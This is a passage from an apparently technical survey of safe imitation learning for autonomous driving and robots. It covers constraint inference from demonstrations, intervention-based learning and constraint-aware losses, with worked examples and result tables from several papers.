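*LEAD* modified the demonstrator PDM-Lite to rely only on what the learner could observe. The modified demonstrator ignored traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. Because the learner had no input for the speed limit, the demonstrator also kept to the typical speed of nearby traffic when that was below the limit. With these and several other changes, such as braking earlier for visible hazards, the learner's score on a CARLA benchmark rose from 22.5 to 34.1, although the demonstrator itself drove no better than before.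 The comparison does not separate the effect of the traffic-light and speed changes from that of the others.

A policy can learn to obey a sign from human demonstrations if its input includes the sign. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained policies on about 60 days of human driving, using a top-down picture of each scene, including stop signs. All five versions, even one trained only to imitate, did well in 20 simulated stop-sign scenes. The final version was also run in 20 scenes with and without the sign drawn in, and it behaved correctly every time. To guard against the copycat problem, the researchers had hidden the car's past movement in half of the training examples. But stop signs are common in city driving, and recordings of human driving may contain few examples of rarer signs.

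### Rules as teachers and as restraints

Policies trained by imitation did learn most of the rules in TrafficSignBench once they had sign inputs and enough compliant demonstrations. The training set had the same number of maps for every type of scene, which addresses the rarity problem from the worked example. But engineers still had to write the sign rules down as constraints first, because they obtained the compliant demonstrations by using the checkers to discard runs that broke the rules.

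Once engineers have written a rule, they can use it to produce training data or to restrict the planner while it drives. In a rough comparison using PlanT-2, the fine-tuned version passed 58.4% of routing scenes, against 38.8% for the constrained version. A demonstration shows the whole detour around a forbidden turn, whereas blocking the turn does not by itself get the car to its destination. The constrained version did better on priority, passing 82.6% of scenes against 57.2%, perhaps because its constraints apply the rule directly at each moment, while the fine-tuned version has to judge when to give way. Smirnova and colleagues did not test fine-tuning and constraints together.

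## Simulated obstacle courses: inferring constraints nobody wrote down

Smirnova and colleagues could write a checker for each traffic sign because the signs' meanings are public. Many other rules exist only in the behaviour of the people who follow them. Nobody tells a kitchen robot not to break the plates, and a forklift driver may avoid one loading bay without ever explaining why. Constraint inference tries to recover such rules from demonstrations by working out which states or actions the demonstrator was deliberately avoiding.

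Most of the experiments use simulated grids and obstacle courses, where the researchers know the true constraint and can count violations. The learner usually knows the aim of the task, such as reaching a goal quickly, and has to infer the constraint.

### Five routes, three of them used

Suppose a warehouse has five equally good routes from the door to the shelves. In 20 recorded trips, the drivers used only routes A, B and C. If all five routes were open and drivers picked one at random, any particular sequence of 20 choices would have a probability of $(1/5)^{20}$. If a rule forbids D and E, the probability of the recorded sequence rises to $(1/3)^{20}$. The rule therefore multiplies the likelihood of the recordings by

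$$\left(\frac{5}{3}\right)^{20} \approx 27{,}000.$$

This is strong evidence, but the odds of such a rule are not 27,000 to 1. Because there are ten ways to pick two routes out of five, drivers choosing freely would leave at least two routes unused about once in 2,700 sets of 20 trips. The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent, so the figure means very little if one driver with a fixed habit made all 20.

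Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general method. Since routes are rarely equally good, they assume that an unrestricted demonstrator takes a path $\xi$ with a probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is the path's total reward. A constraint $C$ removes some paths and shares out their probability among the rest. If none of the $N$ demonstrations breaks the constraint, their probability is

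$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all the paths that $C$ permits. If any demonstration breaks the constraint, the probability is zero. The numerators don't depend on $C$, so the most likely constraint is the one that makes $Z(C)$ as small as possible without ruling out a demonstration. In other words, it forbids the paths that an unrestricted demonstrator would probably have taken but nobody did.

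An unused route is therefore stronger evidence of a ban if it was attractive. Suppose there is also a muddy sixth route that unrestricted drivers would take on 1% of trips. Its absence from 20 recordings multiplies the likelihood of a ban by only 1.2.

Left to itself, this search would forbid everything that the demonstrations do not contain, because every extra ban on an unused path makes $Z(C)$ smaller. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by adding one small constraint at a time:

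1. The program calculates how often an unrestricted demonstrator would visit each state, take each action, or meet each listed feature of the environment.
2. It rules out every candidate that appears in a demonstration, and forbids the most frequent of the rest.
3. It repeats the calculation with the new constraint in place, and stops when another ban would bring the predicted behaviour only slightly closer to the demonstrations.

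This shortcut can miss the best combination, but the shortfall is limited. After two rounds, the paths it forbids have at least 75% of the total probability of those forbidden by the best possible pair of bans. For any number of rounds, the share is at least 63% of what the best set of that many bans would achieve. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the same aim as a trade-off between the likelihood and a penalty on the size of the constraint set.

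In a simulated 9 by 9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the program found the true constraints except for a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the program could match the demonstrations closely while inferring many false constraints.

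Scobee and Sastry also tested the program on other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program had already learned from separate recordings how people cross the same floor when it is empty. It detected the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free cells.

### One stray run

Now suppose that one of the 20 warehouse trips used route D. Any strict rule against D gives the recordings a probability of zero, so the best remaining strict rule forbids only E. The recordings are $(5/4)^{20}$, or about 87, times as likely under that rule as under no rule. A single lapse or faulty recording has therefore made the method miss the ban on D, which is half of the rule. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this weakness, and *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* lists their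 method among several that infer only hard constraints.

The rule against D and E becomes possible again if it allows some violations. Let drivers break it on 5% of trips, choosing D or E equally often. Each permitted route then has a probability of 0.95/3, and each forbidden one has a probability of 0.05/2. Compared with no rule at all, the likelihood improves by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.95/3}{1/5}\right)^{19} \times \frac{0.05/2}{1/5} \approx 770.$$

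The tolerant rule explains the trips better than the strict rule against E alone. But someone has to choose the violation rate or estimate it from the data, and no rate will recover a rule that most people break, such as the speed limit in the lane example.

### Fit, optimise, compare, repeat

A program can check every cell of a small grid, but it cannot list every possible combination of position, speed and steering angle. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network. In the paper's example, two bridges lead to a goal, and a policy trained in a simulator takes the lower one because it is quicker. In the real world there is a lion on that bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, but the expert's detour shows that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

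Their network gives each pair of state $s$ and action $a$ a score $\zeta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. Training runs in a loop:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn as much of the known reward as possible while keeping its predicted violations below a very small limit.
2. The policy acts in the simulator and produces a set of runs.
3. The program compares these runs with the demonstrations and adjusts the network to raise the scores of what the expert did and lower the scores of what only the policy did.
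4. The loop starts again with the new scores.

In the first round, the policy takes the lower bridge and the expert doesn't, so the lower bridge's score falls. Once the policy switches to the upper bridge, its runs resemble the demonstrations and the adjustments cancel out. With $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$ and $M$ policy runs $\hat\tau_j$, the direction of each adjustment is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \zeta(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla \log \zeta(\hat\tau_j).$$

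An extra term pulls all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. Training a new policy in every round is slow, so the program reuses old runs for several adjustments, weighting them to correct for the change in the constraint.

A run's score $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the scores of its steps. A run of 100 steps that each score 0.99 therefore scores only 0.37, and a single step near zero brings the whole run's score close to zero. Papadopoulos and Vouros object that multiplying the scores can make a policy very cautious and gives it no credit for returning to safety after a doubtful step.

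### SafeQIL: caution in unfamiliar states

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, drop the explicit constraint. Their method, SafeQIL, instead changes how actions are valued. It builds on soft actor-critic, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Lu and colleagues used at Waymo. The algorithm's critic estimates each action's Q-value, the total reward expected after taking that action.

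A discriminator estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ came from the demonstrations. In outline, the critic then learns from a mixture of the task reward $r$ and a penalty for unfamiliar states:

$$\phi(s)\,r + \big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log \phi(s).$$

If the task reward is 1, a state with a probability of 0.9 is worth 0.89 and a state with a probability of 0.1 is worth −1.97. SafeQIL also limits the Q-value of each unfamiliar state by pushing it down if it exceeds the value of the most similar demonstrated state. This prevents a shortcut through unfamiliar states from ranking above the demonstrated route just because the critic overestimated it. Because the method evaluates single steps, an action that leads from an unfamiliar state back to a familiar one gets a higher value than one that leads further away.

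A person used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations of each of four simulated robot tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium collection: reaching goals among obstacles, circling inside a boundary, pressing buttons, and pushing an object. The simulator tracks a safety cost, which rises when the robot breaks a constraint. The learners received the task reward but not the safety cost, and they learned from both the recordings and practice in the simulator.

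The table gives the average reward per run, then the average safety cost. The two rows for inverse constrained reinforcement learning use different training settings. The "variational" version estimates a range of possible constraints instead of a single one. Closed-loop imitation does not use the task reward.

| | Goals | Circle | Buttons | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
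| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 | −3.8 / 70 | −0.6 / 57 |
| Inverse constrained, setting 2 | 23.2 / 63 | 28.4 / 178 | 0.3 / 222 | 0.0 / 203 |
| Inverse constrained, setting 7 | −0.5 / 43 | 8.2 / 34 | −15.8 / 146 | 1.2 / 179 |
| Variational version | 21.9 / 63 | 26.3 / 5 | −14.1 / 35 | −9.1 / 56 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 7.2 / 45 | 11.9 / 34 | 0.1 / 98 | 0.8 / 88 |
| Soft actor-critic, no constraint | 27.5 / 49 | 58.8 / 392 | 19.5 / 299 | 1.5 / 245 |

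SafeQIL's safety cost was 30% to 93% lower than the unconstrained learner's across the four tasks. The variational method for inferring a constraint had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of them, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces cost compared with methods that infer a constraint. SafeQIL's advantage is that it gave up less reward on the two hardest tasks, though its reward was still negative on both.

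None of the learned policies came close to the person, who had no safety cost on any task and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four. Some of this gap has little to do with constraints. On the pushing task, the person earned five times as much reward as even the unconstrained learner, so the underlying reinforcement learning was poor at the task. The comparison also leaves out plain behaviour cloning, so it does not show how much the more complex methods improve on it.

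The averages come from three training runs, and the results vary a lot. SafeQIL's average cost on the button task was 70, with a standard deviation of 73. Papadopoulos and Vouros also tuned each method's settings for a good balance between reward and safety cost. An engineer who did not know the constraint could not measure that cost and would have to choose the settings some other way.

Removing parts of SafeQIL had mixed effects on the goal task. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose from 34 to 45 and the reward fell from 5.3 to 1.1. Without the limit on Q-values, the average cost fell to 29 but varied much more between training runs. Without the term that trains the critic directly on the demonstrations, the cost fell to 8 and the reward to −3.7, because the policy became too cautious to do the task.

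More demonstrations did not reliably make SafeQIL safer. On the goal task, its safety cost was 34 with 40 demonstrations, 30 with 80, 34 with 160 and 44 with 320. On the pushing task, the costs for the same dataset sizes were 57, 58, 100 and 77. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person giving the demonstrations gradually changed how they did the task over several days of recording, so the data paired similar states with conflicting actions. They have not tested this explanation, and the results may also reflect a setting they retuned for most of the dataset sizes.

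### Forbidden or merely unattractive?

SafeQIL treats whatever the person did not visit as probably unsafe, but people also avoid places for other reasons. A forklift driver may keep away from a loading bay because it is dangerous, because the floor is bumpy, or because nothing the driver needs is there, and the recordings can be identical in all three cases.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes we know what the demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as distance, and how the vehicle can move. It then looks for paths that are better by that measure but that the demonstrator did not take. If a driver goes 12 m round a bay when there is a 10 m path through it, something on the 10 m path must be off limits. If the driver takes the 10 m path, we can't tell whether a 15 m one is allowed.

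Their program generates many paths that are cheaper than each demonstration and obey all the known limits. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a way to label each cell as safe or unsafe that meets two conditions:

- Every cell on a demonstrated path is safe.
- Every cheaper path contains at least one unsafe cell.

When a long path scores better on the task objective than the demonstration, it is hard to tell which of its cells is unsafe, so the program also changes the demonstrations a small piece at a time. If changing a single point improves a path's score, the new point must be unsafe.

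A grid of 5 by 5 cells has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells. Chou and colleagues count how many of them remain after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Using safe paths only | Using cheaper paths as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstrations of this kind could reduce the last three candidates to one. The candidates differ only in two cells, and no task has a better path that passes through just one of those cells.

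Chou and colleagues prove a more general limit. If the vehicle moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ per step, the program can identify with certainty only an outer layer of the unsafe region, at most $\Delta x$ thick. Any path to the interior must first cross this layer, which could be the only reason the path is unsafe. Identifying the layer is enough for most purposes, because a robot that never enters it never reaches the interior. But the program may not be able to identify the whole layer. For example, when the aim is to minimise distance, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it gives no evidence about its surroundings.

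People do not always take the lowest-cost path, and a driver who carelessly swings wide can make a safe path look unsafe. Chou and colleagues allowed for this in a driving simulator, where people steered round a box and between trees. Their program treated any path that cost less than 90% of the demonstrated one as certainly unsafe. Above that threshold, the probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily, to 50% at 95% of the demonstrated cost and zero at 100%. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

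The approach depends on knowing what the person wanted. If the forklift driver was minimising jolts but the program assumes the goal was to minimise distance, it will wrongly infer that every bumpy stretch of floor is forbidden.

### What several tasks reveal

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that safety rules often stay the same while tasks change. A kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making toast or washing up. If the forklift driver still goes round the loading bay when making deliveries near it, lack of interest in the bay no longer explains the detour. The bay was never off limits if the driver goes through it as soon as a delivery requires it.

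Their training procedure alternates between two steps. For each task, a learner looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies the current constraint. Another program then looks for a new constraint $c$ that the learners break more than the experts do, by maximising

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi^{E}_k, c) \big].$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the learner's policy on task $k$, $\pi^{E}_k$ is the expert's, and $J$ is the expected total violation over a run. With a single task, this search tends to forbid too much. Learners usually act somewhat randomly, so they occasionally end up almost anywhere, and forbidding every place the expert did not visit gives the largest difference in $J$. With several tasks, the experts together visit more places, and the constraint has to permit all of them.

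Identifying the exact constraint would still take an unrealistic variety of experts. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many different experts as there are state-action pairs, provided that the constraint keeps each expert from earning a higher reward and no expert is a mixture of the others. In a 5 by 5 grid with eight moves per cell, that would be up to 200 experts. They regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems and prove a more useful guarantee for the single-task version. If the true constraint is among the candidates, the procedure finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert, and its excess violations shrink towards zero with more rounds of training. The guarantee does not extend to new tasks, where an over-strict constraint could do the most harm.

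How carefully people move is a further clue to how serious a hazard is. Someone may avoid a puddle and a cliff edge equally reliably, so avoidance alone does not show which would be catastrophic. But people slow down and leave more room near the cliff, and an inverse reinforcement learning program that takes these signs of care into account can distinguish the two. For this, the recordings must include speeds as well as positions. Care is an imperfect guide to danger, because people are also careful with a full cup of coffee, and experienced workers can become casual about real dangers.

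### Learning from examples of bad behaviour

When most demonstrators share a bad habit, someone can mark a few runs as bad, which is often easier than writing down what was wrong with them.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, start with a large collection of recordings that all achieve the task but differ in how safe they are, plus a small set of runs that someone has labelled as unsafe. A network learns to assign each step a cost between 0 and 1. Let $C$ be a run's total cost, with later steps counting for slightly less. Training raises the probability

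$$\frac{e^{C(\text{bad run})}}{e^{C(\text{bad run})} + e^{C(\text{other run})}}$$

for pairs of runs drawn from the two sets. If the bad run has a total cost of 3 and the other has a total of 1, the probability is 0.88. Some of the other runs are just as unsafe, so individual comparisons can be wrong, but the bad set is worse on average. A second training term encourages the network to treat neighbouring moments of the same run as similar.

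The policy then minimises the ordinary cloning loss plus a penalty proportional to the future cost that the network predicts. Lu and colleagues used a similar combination, but they wrote the penalty by hand and trained the policy in a simulator, whereas OSIL learns only from recordings. OSIL increases the weight on the penalty when the policy's actions have a higher cost than the demonstrators' actions, and reduces it when the policy is safer.

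Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with obstacles or boundaries. Plain cloning of the mixed recordings earned a high reward but had a high safety cost. OSIL also earned a high reward, and was about as safe as a method that had access to the true rewards and costs. On one task, they varied the number of bad runs from 5 to 50. OSIL was less safe with fewer bad runs, because they showed fewer ways to go wrong, but it outperformed the other methods throughout.

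Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that programs generated the recordings in this benchmark, so the results provide little evidence about human error. The method also depends on the judgement of whoever labels the runs. If someone marks the fastest drivers in the lane example as bad, the network can learn to penalise speed, but the labels don't specify 50 km/h as the limit.

### A cautious teacher and a fast one

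It can be easier to ask for two kinds of demonstration than for one that is both safe and fast. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, combine a set of cautious demonstrations, which may be slow, with a set of fast ones, which may be unsafe. They add a larger collection of unlabelled recordings that shows how the machine moves. The program looks for the policy that behaves as much like the fast demonstrator as possible without doing anything that the cautious demonstrator never did:

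$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d_\pi \,\|\, d_{\text{fast}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{supp}(d_\pi) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(d_{\text{cautious}}).$$

$d$ describes how often a policy or demonstrator is in each state and takes each action there, and $\operatorname{supp}$ is the set of state-action pairs that occur at all. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section. Suppose a cautious driver takes a corner wide nine times out of ten and tight once. A fast driver usually takes it tight and sometimes cuts across the pavement. A policy that blends the two drivers' habits would often go wide and might still cut across the pavement. DexDICE should stay off the pavement and take the tight line every time, because the cautious driver has shown that the tight line is acceptable.

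The program has to use a limited number of recordings to estimate what the cautious demonstrator might have done. It trains a classifier to tell the cautious set from the unlabelled collection, then sets a threshold that fewer than 1% of the cautious examples score below. Anything that scores below the threshold counts as unsafe.

On 38 simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations of each kind, DexDICE stayed within the safety limit on 31. On 19 tasks, counting near-ties, it had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. Plain cloning of the fast set stayed within the limit on only 5. A method that matches how often the cautious demonstrator does things was safe on 32 tasks but had the best reward among the safe methods on only 9, so DexDICE's gain over it was mostly in reward. Seo and colleagues had sorted the simulated recordings into sets using the true rewards and costs,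 which would not be available for an unknown constraint.

They also tested the method on a real mobile robot that had to drive past two obstacles to a goal. A single operator recorded 114 runs with a joystick, ten of them deliberately aggressive and ten deliberately conservative. Each method then drove the course ten times. A violation is a moment when the robot is closer to an obstacle than a set safe distance:

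| Method | Reached the goal | Seconds to goal | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 | 3.8% |
| Cloning only actions judged safe | 6 of 10 | 15.8 | 6.4% |
| Matching both sets of runs | 8 of 10 | 15.9 | 0.7% |
| Offline safe learning with estimated costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 | 4.9% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 | 0.0% |

The clone trained on the cautious runs was slow and still came too close to the obstacles, which can happen when a clone's errors compound. DexDICE was more than twice as fast and had no violations, but ten trials are too few to establish how safe it is. A robot that fails on a quarter of its runs would complete ten in a row about 6% of the time, and the difference between eight and ten successes could easily be due to chance.

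Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal version of the policy has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. These conditions include that everything in the cautious demonstrations is actually safe and that the classifier's error is small everywhere. If the cautious operator has a dangerous habit, the first condition fails, so the guarantee no longer applies and the policy may copy the habit.

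The trained policy also differs from the ideal one because it chooses actions from a bell curve, which gives every action some probability, including those outside the safe set. Replacing each proposed action with one from the safe set just before the robot moves removes much of this difference, though it also reduces reward somewhat. But the robot can reach a state where no available action is in the safe set, and even when one exists, a quick search may not find it.

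## Two racing cars: limits taught by interventions and limits built into training

A learner that has only recordings must guess which places people were deliberately avoiding. Two groups of researchers gave racing cars more direct information about limits. One had a person watch a small real car and take over when it drove badly. The other specified the edge of the track as the limit and built it into the training of a simulated car.

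### Turning a takeover into inequalities

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) used a one-tenth-scale car. At each moment, its controller chooses among 64 manoeuvres, each covering about 3 m. It gives every manoeuvre $a$ in situation $s$ a cost $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost is a weighted sum of a few measurements, such as whether the path crosses a boundary, how sharply it turns and how close it comes to an obstacle, and learning adjusts the weights $\theta$.

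HG-DAgger, the variant of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, trains only on what the person does while in control. Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning, also uses the timing. It assumes that the person has some standard of good-enough driving in mind, leaves the car alone while it meets that standard, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. Each run then puts three constraints on the cost:

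- While the person lets the car drive, $Q_\theta(s,a) \le B$.
- In the last 15 steps before a takeover, $Q_\theta(s,a) > B$.
- During the takeover, $Q_\theta(s,a) < Q_\theta(s,a')$ for the person's action $a$ and every other action $a'$.

The team set the fixed threshold $B$ to 0. The constraints can conflict, so training minimises the total amount by which the costs break them. Suppose the car drifts towards a wall and its steering has a cost of −0.3 just before the person takes over. That cost should have been above 0, so the step adds 0.3 to the loss. If the person's steering then has a cost of 0.5 and some alternative has a cost of 0.2, that pair adds another 0.3.

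In each round of training, the car drives a short stretch, the program labels the steps and adds them to the earlier ones, and the engineer retrains the weights on the whole collection.

Suppose the car can go left or right at a fork, and going left always leads to trouble. The person takes over each time and demonstrates the way out. A policy trained only on the takeovers can copy the way out perfectly and still go left every time, because its training data do not cover the fork. Expert Intervention Learning also uses the timing of the takeovers, which lets it mark the left turn as bad. Spencer and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to DAgger's, and a version of it holds even if the person only presses a stop button.

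### What a minute of help taught the car

The real car had to get round a sharp right-hand corner. A human expert supervised it, with instructions to intervene as consistently as possible to prevent collisions and jerky steering. Every method started from the same very bad weights and one complete demonstration, and had 24 rounds of up to 70 steps. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions, and how the final policy drove:

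| | Steps driven by the person | Total steps | Jerkiness | Average distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

The 311 steps are about a minute of expert control. Plain cloning never learned to avoid collisions, even though the person drove all 1,680 of its steps. This is strong evidence for letting the learner drive, but weaker evidence for using the timing of takeovers, because HG-DAgger learned the corner with fewer steps of both kinds. Using the timing did improve the quality of the driving. HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, probably because its data was mostly abrupt recoveries.

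With both methods, the car also drove much closer to obstacles than the person did. This follows from the aim of driving well enough that nobody intervenes. The car learns to drive in ways the supervisor will tolerate, which can be less cautious than how the supervisor would drive.

In simulation, the supervisor was a program with hand-tuned weights that took over when the cost of the car's action passed a threshold. Expert Intervention Learning needed the least data there, both in total and from the supervisor. The team also varied the threshold. A supervisor that stepped in too readily did more work and prevented mistakes the car could have learned from, while one that hardly ever stepped in taught it very little.

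### Late and clumsy corrections

Corrections are also demonstrations, with their own sources of noise. People need time to react, and a takeover often begins in a situation that the car should never have reached, as *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Spencer and colleagues' method can therefore mark the start of a takeover as bad, although they did not need to do this with their skilled driver.

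A late takeover also mislabels the steps before it. Suppose a drifting car builds up 0.1 units of error per step. An attentive supervisor who tolerates a total of 0.5 takes over at the sixth step, and a distracted one who tolerates 2 takes over at the twenty-first. If the program always marks the last 15 steps as bad, it includes nine good steps in the first case. In the second, it treats the first six steps of the drift as good, though these are the steps the car most needs to avoid.

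Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe a robot that veers off its path and a supervisor who steps in just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid the tree at the last moment, but not to stay on the path. In their tests, the policy learned less from late interventions than from prompt ones, although delay might have helped by adding variety to the data. They also expect delays to grow as a policy improves, because supervisors come to trust it to correct small mistakes. When people supervised their simulated vehicles, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash.

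To correct for the delay, they ask the supervisor afterwards roughly how late each intervention was. A program then compares pairs of driving stretches. If one supervisor intervened in the first stretch and an equally strict or stricter supervisor let the second pass, the first must be worse. From these pairs the program learns a cost for each action, using the same comparison formula as OSIL in the previous section. The policy learns to copy the corrections and avoid high-cost actions. In simulation, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay.

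Inconsistent supervision may be harder to fix. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the earlier paper, added a racing game. The supervisor was a trained network that often scored similar-looking situations very differently. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, then stopped improving. The team considers this a good indication of how a novice supervisor might affect the learner.

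The assumption that a takeover follows a bad action also fails with real supervisors. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks. The robot's latest action was about as good when people took over as when they didn't. Takeovers differed in that the robot had stopped making progress over a longer stretch. The corrections were worse than ordinary human demonstrations and often followed a different plan from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the other side.

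For this reason, Teegavarapu and colleagues treat a correction as a suggestion to explore. Their reinforcement learning method adds a bonus to the value of the person's actions but keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps before the takeover, since otherwise the robot would learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. The bonus fades as interventions become rare, so the robot can eventually outperform a mediocre teacher. The method's success rate was 10–50% higher than that of competing methods. Unlike Spencer and colleagues' method, it requires a reward for completing the task.

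### Pushing the demonstrator towards danger

An engineer can also obtain recordings of recoveries without letting a half-trained policy drive. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, disturb the demonstrator instead. Their method, SafeGIL, works as follows at each step:

1. The demonstrator chooses an action.
2. A program adds a push in the most dangerous direction, with a randomly chosen limit on its strength.
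3. The machine carries out the combined action, but the recorder stores only the demonstrator's own choice.

The machine drifts towards obstacles, and the recordings show how the demonstrator steers away from them. An ordinary clone then trains on these recordings. As in the lane example, wobbles help when the recorded responses to them are correct. SafeGIL concentrates them where a mistake would do the most harm.

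To find the most dangerous direction to push the machine, the program computes a safety value for every state before recording starts. The value measures how close the machine will come to failure under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. If the value is negative, the worst disturbance can force a failure no matter how the machine is controlled. The program pushes in the direction that lowers this value fastest.

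Ciftci and colleagues tested the method with three demonstrators. The first was a planning program that steered a simulated wheeled robot between obstacles. The clone collided in 19% of runs with pushes of up to 20% of the robot's maximum turning rate, and in 7% with pushes of up to 60%. With the larger pushes, its successful runs also scored about 6% worse on the demonstrator's own measure. Random disturbances did not make the clone safer.

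The second was a simple controller that kept a simulated aircraft on the runway while it taxied. It had the aircraft's exact position, whereas the clone had only images from a camera on the wing. The clone left the runway in 66% of runs when the pushes were weak and in 11% when they were strong, though with strong pushes it stayed further from the centre line.

The third demonstrator was a person who used a game controller to fly a small, real quadrotor between obstacles. The researchers tested each clone five times on each of four courses, two of which were not in the training data. The ordinary clone collided in 11 of 20 flights and the SafeGIL clone in none. A quadrotor that crashed on one flight in ten would still complete 20 flights in a row without a crash about 12% of the time, so the result shows a large improvement but does not establish that the crash rate is low.

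The method requires a definition of failure and at least a rough model of how the machine moves. It also makes the demonstrator's job harder, and too strong a push can create a situation the demonstrator cannot recover from. Ciftci and colleagues suggest pushes of 20–30% of the control range as the best compromise between safety and performance, although much stronger pushes gave the fewest failures in their simulations.

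### An error towards the wall

Supervision lets people convey limits they cannot write down. The edge of a racetrack is easy to specify, so an engineer can put it into the training objective instead of having someone watch for it.

Ordinary cloning has no such information. Suppose the demonstrator takes a bend with the wheel at 10 degrees, and steering more would bring the car closer to the inside wall. A clone that steers at 9 degrees and one that steers at 11 have the same squared error, 1, although only the second is heading for that wall. This hardly matters in the middle of a wide road, but a racing driver uses the whole track and most of the tyres' grip, so a small error in the wrong direction can be impossible to correct.

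Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, add a term that depends on the direction of the error. In slightly simplified notation, the loss for each situation is

$$\|\pi_\theta(s) - a\|^2 \;-\; \lambda \log p\big(f(s, \pi_\theta(s))\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the clone's action and $a$ is the demonstrator's. The function $f$ predicts the next state, and $p$ estimates the probability that this state is safe, meaning that the car can still reach its goal from there without breaking a limit. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the next state is safe with a probability of 0.99 at 9 degrees and 0.6 at 11 degrees, the losses are 1.01 and 1.51. Training now favours the error away from the wall.

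Two networks learn $f$ and $p$ from the car's own runs. Every state in a successful run must have been safe. A failed run is harder to label, because a car that crashes at the third bend may have driven safely through the first. The program therefore drops a state from a failed run if nearby safe states surround it, and labels the rest unsafe.

The demonstrators were controllers with exact data about the car, and all tests took place in a simulator based on CARLA. The comparison method was DAgger with the ordinary squared error. When the clone also had exact data, the new loss required less training than the comparison method to produce a policy that could race for 50 consecutive laps, and the average lap times were similar. When the clone had only a camera and speed measurements, training with the new loss got it to 50 laps within about 80 training passes, while the comparison clone never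 completed more than ten.

The camera-based clone lost speed in exchange for this, averaging 5.67 seconds a lap compared with the demonstrator's 4.81. Cao and colleagues also stopped training when performance peaked, because it varied greatly from one training pass to the next. An engineer using the method would, like them, need a simulator to find the peak.

### Alternating imitation with safety

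A weighted penalty has a further drawback, which Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, set out. Suppose the demonstrator steers at 12 degrees where anything above 10 is unsafe. If the loss is $(v-12)^2$ plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance beyond 10, the best angle is

$$v = \frac{12 + 10\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The clone steers at 11 degrees with a weight of 1 and at 10.2 degrees with a weight of 9, but no finite weight brings the angle down to 10. Larger weights also require smaller training steps, so the clone learns everything else more slowly.

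Their October 2026 method keeps the two aims apart. Each cycle has two parts:

1. One imitation step moves the clone's actions towards the demonstrator's.
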